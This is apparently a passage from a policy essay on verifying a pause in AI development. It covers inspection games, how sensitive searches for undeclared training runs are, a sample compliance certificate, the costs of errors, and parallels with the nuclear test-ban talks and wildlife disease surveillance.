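Early detection always reduces the necessary penalty by the whole gain from cheating. False alarms increase the necessary penalty, because an honest country then also risks being penalized and has less reason to stay honest.

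A search can be good enough to deter cheating and still be likely to miss it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that have paused AI development. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side catches it and resumes the race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time, and reducing that to 10 percent would take about six times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, but other values would still leave a gap between deterring a violation and reliably detecting one.

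In Gan's model, the monitoring needed to deter a secret program also increases over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a program started later catches up faster. The other side has 12 months to notice and respond to a program started at the beginning of the pause, but less than six months if it starts two years in. If monitoring stayed at the level that gave a 32 percent chance of detection within 12 months, the chance of detecting the later program in time would be about 17 percent, which is too low to deter it.

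Deterrence strengthens a certificate less than the drop in violations suggests, because it works best on violators who would have been caught anyway. In the earlier example of hidden sites, half the projects were careless and half were careful, and the search missed 1.2 percent of the careless ones and 57.6 percent of the careful ones. With a 10 percent prior, a clean search gives a 96.8 percent probability that there was no such project. Suppose the search scares off every careless project, which halves the prior to 5 percent. Using the old average sensitivity of 71 percent would raise the probability to 98.5 percent. But only careful projects remain, and the search detects just 42 percent of those, so the correct figure is 97.1 percent.

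The same selection makes a common defeat more dangerous. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) argues that verification can stabilize an agreement by making it harder to build a large lead in secret, as long as nobody has compromised the verification mechanisms. A government that has compromised them knows that it is safe from detection. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a government has defeated the whole system, and that the chance it carries out a run is 50 percent if it has and 6 percent if it has not. The overall prior probability of a run is still about 10 percent, but nearly half of all runs now take place where the search is useless, so the worked example's sensitivity falls to 41 percent.

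Inspectors respond to incentives as well. In the standard game described in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025), an inspector loses k by inspecting and gains r by catching a violator. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the chance of a violation is above k ÷ r, so perfectly rational players settle at that rate. If r is 20 times k, the violation rate is 5 percent. A heavier penalty for violators doesn't change that rate in the model, because inspectors respond by inspecting less.

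If a regime updates its prior every year, then after a decade of clean results the calculated chance of a violation may look too small to a finance ministry to justify the expense of inspections. But the inspections are one reason the results are clean, and cutting them would weaken that deterrent. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) describes the ideal scheme as one that induces legal behavior, so a scheme that succeeds will find few violations. In inspection games, the inspector avoids this problem by committing to a level of inspection in advance. A treaty could do the same by fixing a minimum number of random checks that doesn't depend on anyone's current estimate of the risk.

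### How much of the model to publish

A certificate persuades only people who can check how the regime arrived at it, but violators could use a full account of the calculation to find the weakest route. Inspection games suggest a partial solution. In the game with two sites, the inspector can announce that a coin toss will choose the site without losing anything, and has to hide only the result. Von Stengel finds that an inspector who can commit to a random schedule does better than one who can't, because the other side then acts legally as long as inspections remain. A regime could therefore publish the number of checks, the pool it draws them from and the odds of each being chosen. It could keep the draw secret until the inspectors arrive, but publish a hash of it beforehand so that outsiders could later confirm that nobody had changed it.

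Munich's public transport shows what happens when people can anticipate a random inspection. By Avenhaus's calculation, fines should just cover the cost of ticket inspections if inspectors and passengers both respond rationally. In 1997 the city treasurer complained that they covered only about half. Avenhaus thinks one reason was that habitual fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before they could check anyone.

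Random selection protects only the part of the search that is random. If a classifier misses a particular disguise, or analysts can't recognize a certain type of building, publishing that fact helps a violator every time. A domestic regulator could show such details to a few independent experts under secrecy rules. This is harder between rival governments, because the experts best able to judge the search may work for the country being monitored. The regime could publish the sensitivity for its weakest route without naming the route, although a well-informed government could probably guess it.

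Openness can also discourage violations. Brown and Cox point out that attackers who learn more about their chances may give up on attacks they would otherwise have tried. In their example, the total chance of an attack falls from 100 to 72 percent if the attacker can find out in advance whether each option would work. A regime with strong coverage of every route therefore has good reason to advertise it, though one with an obvious gap would do better to close the gap first.

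### Replacing averages with minimums

The sampling formula applies almost unchanged when an operator is trying to hide a run. If inspectors choose chip-hours at random from a complete record, no chip-hours are safer than others for hiding a run, however much the operator knows about the method. At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, 36 checks still have a 95 percent chance of exposing a run of 10^26 operations if every check recognizes false records. That chance falls to 77 percent if each check has only an independent 50 percent chance of recognizing them, and to zero if the violator has found a disguise that fools every check. The formula for interpreting a search that finds nothing also still applies, because it is a rule of probability, but it needs more cautious inputs.

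The table applies those inputs to the worked example one after another. The third row keeps the weakest route but counts only its best component, the registry, in case the others detect nothing that the registry misses.

| Assumption | Sensitivity | No run, 10% prior | No run, 50% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares for the routes, independent components | 79% | 97.7% | 82.8% |
| Violator chooses the weakest route | 54% | 95.2% | 68.7% |
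| Only the best component on that route counts | 40% | 93.8% | 62.5% |
| Also a 10% chance that the violator has defeated everything | 36% | 93.4% | 61.0% |

The cautious assumptions cut the search's sensitivity by more than half. This matters little to a government that already trusted the other side, because its probability that no undeclared run took place falls by only four percentage points. For a government that started at even odds, the probability falls by 22 points, which leaves it not much better informed than before the search.

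Governments might find it easier to agree on the sensitivity column than on the other two. Avenhaus and Krieger show that if inspectors assume a violation is under way, the best plan for detecting it quickly depends only on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. Analyzing deterrence also requires political quantities, such as what each side would gain from cheating. Two rivals could therefore accept the same guaranteed sensitivity without disclosing their priors.

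Even the last row covers only the three routes on the list. Inspection may have zero sensitivity to a route the inspectors haven't thought of. If they have to assume that such a route exists and that the violator knows it, a search that finds nothing leaves any prior probability of a violation unchanged. Inspection can't rule out such a route, so the guarantee has to list the routes it covers, and someone has to judge how likely the list is to be complete.

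## What could a certificate say, and how sure is sure enough?

Governments that disagree about the prior can still find a certificate useful if it reports the sensitivity of the search separately. The draft below uses the most cautious figures from the worked example and assumes 10 percent for smaller runs. Country A and the Joint Secretariat are fictional.

### A model certificate

> The Joint Secretariat searched Country A for undeclared AI training runs that passed 10^26 operations between January 1 and December 31, 2028. It found none and cleared every alarm. The search covered runs at one hidden site with at least 10,700 H100-equivalents, lasting up to 270 days; runs using 2.9 million chip-days at declared data centers; and runs spread over unregistered sites of up to 16 H100-equivalents each, lasting up to 740 days. It did not cover other methods, or chips that people in Country A rent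 abroad. If any run of these kinds took place, the search had at least a 36 percent chance of finding it. For runs of 10^25 operations, the chance was at least 10 percent. Readers who put the chance of a run of 10^26 operations at 1 percent before the search should now be 99.4 percent sure that there was none. Those who began at 10 percent should be 93.4 percent sure, and those who began at 50 percent should be 61 percent sure. These figures count only the best detection method for each kind of run. They also assume a 10 percent chance, estimated by the Secretariat's experts, that a violator had defeated the whole system. This certificate expires on December 31, 2029.

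The secretariat would have to settle the first two paragraphs before the search began. Meletis and colleagues say that veterinary authorities should define in advance what counts as a case, the population, the period, and the design prevalence. If the secretariat chose the run size afterward, it could pick one that its search was good at finding.

The 36 percent is the sensitivity for the route where detection is weakest. On the same cautious assumptions, sensitivity is 45 percent for a hidden site and 72 percent for a declared site. The secretariat could keep these two figures in a confidential annex, since publishing all three would show a violator which route to choose.

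Some published wildlife research already reports its results this way. *Chlamydia pecorum prevalence in South Australian koala (Phascolarctos cinereus) populations* uses 22 years of surveillance to estimate whether the koalas on Kangaroo Island are free of a bacterial infection. Confidence that they are is at least 95 percent if the bacterium, once present, would infect at least 2 percent of the koalas (the design prevalence) and has at most a 7 percent chance of arriving each year (the introduction risk). A table gives the results for other assumptions, so readers who disagree about the introduction risk can still use it. The average estimate is 99.9 percent for a design prevalence of 5 percent and an introduction risk of 1 percent, but only 39 percent for a design prevalence of 1 percent and an introduction risk of 20 percent.

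A certificate for training runs should avoid the word "free". According to *Evaluation of the application of the Czech Republic*, the European Union stopped describing countries as free of classical scrapie, a brain disease of sheep and goats, in 2013. The disease takes so long to develop, and is so hard to test for in live animals, that the EU now recognizes a "negligible risk" instead. The same reasoning applies to training runs, but "negligible" would leave readers to guess how small the risk was.

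The certificate needs an expiry date because people would use a finding about 2028 to judge whether they were safe in 2030. The finding would still be accurate, but by then a training run of 10^25 operations might produce a model that once took 10^26, and someone could have assembled a new stock of hidden chips.

### Letting readers supply the prior

Conservationists face a similar decision when they have to declare that an invasive species has gone from an island. Ramsey, Anderson and Gormley (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, rearrange the formula for an empty search to show how sensitive the search must be to reach a chosen level of confidence. If π is the prior probability of a run and p is the confidence a reader wants, the search needs a sensitivity of

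s = [1 − (1 − π) ÷ p] ÷ π.

A government that starts with a 10 percent prior that an undeclared run took place needs a sensitivity of 53 percent to be 95 percent sure that none did, and 91 percent to be 99 percent sure. A government that starts at even odds needs 95 percent sensitivity to be 95 percent sure. The 36 percent sensitivity in the draft would give 95 percent confidence only to readers whose prior was below about 8 percent.

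If the secretariat published only the final probability, a reader with a different prior couldn't correct it. Two governments that see the 36 percent can each calculate a final probability from their own prior.

### What a mistake would cost

None of this settles how much confidence is enough. One approach from disease surveillance is to compare the cost of searching with the expected cost of error, which Meletis and colleagues define as the chance of each kind of mistake multiplied by the cost of its consequences. With perfect specificity, the only mistake is a missed infection. A regime looking for hidden training runs should also count the cost of falsely accusing someone. If H is the harm from a missed run, a is the chance of accusing an innocent country, and F is the cost of doing so, then

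total cost = π × (1 − s) × H + cost of inspection + (1 − π) × a × F.

The table compares three searches, assuming a 10 percent prior and a cost of $20 billion for a false accusation. All the inputs are invented, and the last three columns give the total cost in billions of dollars.

| Search | Sensitivity | Inspection cost | Chance of false accusation | Harm of $10 billion | Harm of $50 billion | Harm of $500 billion |
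|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 36% | $0.1 billion | 0.5% | 0.8 | 3.4 | 32.2 |
| Medium | 60% | $0.5 billion | 1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 20.7 |
| Thorough | 90% | $2 billion | 3% | 2.6 | 3.0 | 7.5 |

The light search is cheapest overall if a missed run would do $10 billion of harm, the medium search if it would do $50 billion, and the thorough search if it would do $500 billion. If they find nothing, these searches give 93.4, 95.7 and 98.9 percent confidence, respectively, that no run took place, so the confidence worth paying for rises with the potential harm. The thorough search becomes the best choice once that harm exceeds about $62 billion, or about $630 billion for a government that initially sees a 1 percent chance that a run took place.

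A government that already has the certificate must instead choose between relying on it and responding as if a run had taken place. If a response costs $5 billion and would prevent all the harm, the government should rely on the certificate only if the remaining probability of a run is below $5 billion divided by the harm. It therefore needs more than 90 percent confidence that no run took place if the harm would be $50 billion, and more than 99 percent if it would be $500 billion.

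Ecologists in Tokyo made this kind of calculation with real costs after poisoning two colonies of Argentine ants. Sakamoto, Kumagai and Goka (2017), in *Declaration of local chemical eradication of the Argentine ant*, put monthly monitoring at 40,000 yen and the cost of stopping too soon at about 60 times that at one site and 88 times at the other. Stopping was cheapest when they were 95 percent sure the ants had gone. Waiting until they were 99 percent sure cost 24 percent more at one site and 21 percent more at the other. They still recommended waiting, because monitoring was cheap and the cost of an escape was hard to predict.

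The best time to stop searching also depended little on the stakes. It moved by only five months when Sakamoto and colleagues varied the cost of an escape from 25 to 200 times the monthly cost, because every clean survey sharply reduced the chance that ants remained. Verifiers of AI training can't count on this, because a violator may have defeated the whole system, in which case further searches with the same system add nothing.

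The harm from a secretly trained model may be impossible to price, because it could range from a lost commercial advantage to a catastrophe. Ramsey and colleagues note a similar problem in conservation, where many managers care most about losses such as extinctions. They can't convert those losses into money, so they try to avoid falsely declaring success.

A fixed threshold avoids this problem and is easier to explain, but someone still has to choose it. New Zealand declares an area free of bovine tuberculosis in wildlife once the estimated probability exceeds 95 percent. According to *Roll-Back Eradication of Bovine Tuberculosis (TB) From Wildlife in New Zealand*, the program's managers, farming organizations and government funders chose that figure subjectively. They accept that they may wrongly declare up to 5 percent of areas free. The risk of at least one error grows with the number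 of areas. Ramsey and colleagues calculate that if ten zones each have a 95 percent probability of freedom, the probability that all ten are free is only 60 percent. If the risks were independent, ten national certificates at 95 percent would likewise give only a 60 percent probability that none of the ten countries had an undeclared training run.

### Three inspections or seven

Governments have already had to decide how much doubt to tolerate, for example in the 1963 dispute over nuclear test inspections. Daley treats the numbers in that dispute as political judgments. In Daley's view, scientists can narrow the range of reasonable answers but can't choose one.

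The history of the numbers mostly supports him. In 1960, the United States suggested 20 inspections a year and the Soviet Union proposed three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. By December 1962, the United States was asking for eight to ten. The Soviets believed that the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had offered two to four in a private conversation. Dean denied it, and the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that no interpreter had been present. The United States lowered its request to seven in February 1963. A press report from that April, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, describes a British and American offer thought to be 30 inspections over seven years, or about four a year. In July, Khrushchev refused to allow any.

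Khrushchev had told Kennedy in January that inspections were unnecessary and that he was accepting two or three only to reach an agreement. The number of inspections the Americans wanted had more technical basis, and it may have fallen partly because seismology improved. In March 1963, The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban* argued that advances in detection had made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted.

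Calculating sensitivity, the chance of catching a secret test, would have changed the argument. Suppose seismologists had 50 unidentified tremors a year and one of them was a secret test. Three random inspections would have a 6 percent chance of catching it, and seven would have a 14 percent chance. If better instruments reduced the unidentified tremors to ten, the chances would be 30 and 70 percent. On these assumed figures, three inspections with good instruments would be more likely to catch the test than seven with poor ones.

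Leaving underground tests out of the treaty removed the need for on-site inspections. A regime for AI training could make the same compromise by certifying only the routes it can search well. Leaving out the small-sites route would raise the minimum sensitivity in the draft from 36 to 45 percent, but violators could then use a route that the certificate doesn't cover.

### Can verifiers learn less and still be sure?

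Daley's main claim is that the problems of verification make each other worse. A government that fears espionage restricts access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use that doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more intrusive monitoring and so increases the fear of espionage. Better AI doesn't necessarily help, because an analyst who uses it to find hidden runs can also use it to work out a laboratory's schedule by combining harmless-looking records with satellite images and hiring data.

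Daley's remedy is to design monitoring so that the answer about compliance can be separated from everything else inspectors might learn, and so that the inspected country can check what information left the site. Several proposals attempt this:

- *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* would send all of a cluster's traffic through a device that records fingerprints of the encrypted data. The operator would then have to show that randomly chosen outputs were close to what a permitted computation would predict. The better the prediction, the less room there is to smuggle out the results of secret work.
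- *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a data center that both sides have checked, where computers could test private records without revealing them. It concludes that governments could verify rules on AI work in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.
- Zero-knowledge proofs would let an operator prove a statement about a computation without disclosing anything else. They are still too inefficient for large training runs, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, and Cankaya would rely on re-running the work until they become practical.

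Inside declared data centers, these methods could do a lot to break Daley's loop. At the site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, raising the chance of detection from 95 to 99 percent increases the number of checks from 36 to 56. If each check reveals only whether a record matches, the operator discloses just 20 more yes-or-no answers. Daley cautions that researchers have so far shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in only six narrow tasks, not across a whole regime facing a hostile state.

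The loop is much harder to break at a suspected hidden site, because an inspector has to enter the building or at least approach it. Scher and Thiergart recommend building AI data centers away from military installations so that monitoring exposes fewer secrets, but a government hiding a run has no reason to follow that advice. The draft certificate's 36 percent comes from small unregistered sites, so even perfect privacy at declared data centers wouldn't raise it.

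Limits on what inspectors see may also fail to win over a suspicious government. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying while inspectors traveled to a site, but the offer did not persuade the Soviet government.

Yet rivals have sometimes accepted intrusive inspections. Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100. The highest scores went to the 1991 START treaty (58.69), New START (56.84) and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles (53.74), all between Washington and Moscow. Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention got only 18.82. Wan and colleagues think political conditions explain these exceptions better than danger does, and that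 Washington and Moscow agreed to strict verification because both had equal reason and ability to demand it. Daley's loop is therefore a tendency that governments can overcome, most easily when they have similar amounts to hide and to gain.

### Who signs

A country could certify itself, but a rival would give its certificate little weight. It could instead submit its evidence to outside experts, as the Czech Republic did when it asked to have its scrapie status recognized. Rival countries could also certify each other, but then every certificate would depend on relations between them. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* proposes that Australia provide verification, though China might not regard an American ally as neutral.

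The Soviet Union raised this difficulty in the test ban talks. The United States wanted a single administrator to run the detection system, while the Soviets wanted a three-person body that would not favor either side. Khrushchev did not want Soviet defense to be subject "to the will of a third party," as the U.S. State Department quotes him. But if each side has a veto in a joint body, either can block any certificate it dislikes.

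A joint secretariat could avoid both problems by certifying only what it did and how sensitive its search was. Experts from each country would sign the sensitivity figure or attach their own with reasons. Each government would then judge compliance for itself. Joint experiments beforehand would make the experts more likely to agree on the figure. An international group of scientists spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. Daley thinks AI verification needs much shorter cycles.

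### Ambiguous findings and withdrawal

A single unexplained clue can outweigh a weak search. Suppose a reader starts with a 90 percent probability that no run took place. If a search with the draft's 36 percent sensitivity finds nothing, that probability rises to 93.4 percent. If the secretariat also can't trace a shipment of chips, and this clue has a likelihood ratio of 3, as in the earlier example, the probability falls to 82.4 percent.

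The secretariat should therefore withhold the certificate while it investigates. Daley calls for a rapid challenge process and graduated consequences, such as extra inspections or a suspension of market access. A fixed deadline would help, because a two-month dispute over inspectors' access could take up most of a 90-day run. If the deadline passes without an answer, the secretariat should not issue the certificate. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* supports placing the burden of proof on those who declare freedom from disease when a mistaken declaration would have serious consequences.

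An innocent cause can produce many alarms at once. In the winter of 2016–17, Danish meat inspectors saw a surge in pigs with what looked like tuberculosis. Alban, Hansen and colleagues (2023), in *Identification of optimal time for change of surveillance strategy*, report that the cause was untreated peat containing a bacterium related to the one that causes tuberculosis. A secretariat that counted each pig as independent evidence would have become almost certain of a tuberculosis outbreak that didn't exist.

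Once issued, a certificate should be easy to correct. If the secretariat confirms an undeclared run in 2028, it has to withdraw the certificate for that year and recalculate the sensitivities for the others. It should also correct a certificate if it learns that part of the search didn't work. For example, if someone had broken the monitoring inside declared data centers, informants would be the best remaining method for that route, and the guaranteed minimum would fall from 36 to 27 percent. The secretariat could then revise the certificate rather than withdraw it, but would have to check every earlier one that relied on the same equipment.

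Withdrawing a certificate shouldn't automatically end the agreement. Danish experts whom Alban and colleagues consulted expected foreign buyers to tolerate a few cases of tuberculosis if the authorities quickly eradicated them, but to react if Denmark lost its official tuberculosis-free status. If withdrawing a certificate always ended the treaty, the secretariat would face heavy pressure to explain away bad news. The 1963 treaty left the decision to governments by giving them a separate right to withdraw from it.

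### The case against publishing a number

The objection to publishing any figure is that people will take it more seriously than it deserves. The 36 percent in the draft is the product of two guesses, and its two digits suggest a precision that neither guess has. Wan and colleagues report their treaty scores to two decimal places, although the scores depend on weights they chose themselves.

A number is also easy to misuse. An opponent of the agreement could quote the draft's 64 percent chance of missing a run as an admission, while a government that wanted to keep the agreement could quote the 99.4 percent. Daley describes how opponents of a test ban exploited a real technical problem, which was that a nuclear explosion might be muffled by setting it off in a large cavern. They could choose the assumptions most favorable to a cheater and treat any remaining chance of successful cheating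 as a reason to reject the ban. The International Atomic Energy Agency avoids such arguments by giving no probability for its broader conclusion.

A certificate that gives no number is just as uncertain, and its claim can't be checked. If a secretariat promises a sensitivity of at least 36 percent and then catches only one of 20 mock runs, the result is strong evidence against that claim, because a search that good would do so badly in only about one in 600 such tests. No test result could contradict a promise of "credible assurance." Opponents can exaggerate the doubt whether or not the certificate states it, but if it doesn't, supporters have no figure to answer them with.

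The better response to false precision is to publish rounded figures with ranges and let people change the inputs. In the draft, "about one chance in three" would serve readers as well as 36 percent. Wan and colleagues offer an online tool that recalculates their rankings when users adjust the weights. Where publishing parts of the calculation would help a violator, Daley suggests that a panel trusted by both sides test the system, keep its methods secret and release its conclusions with their uncertainty.
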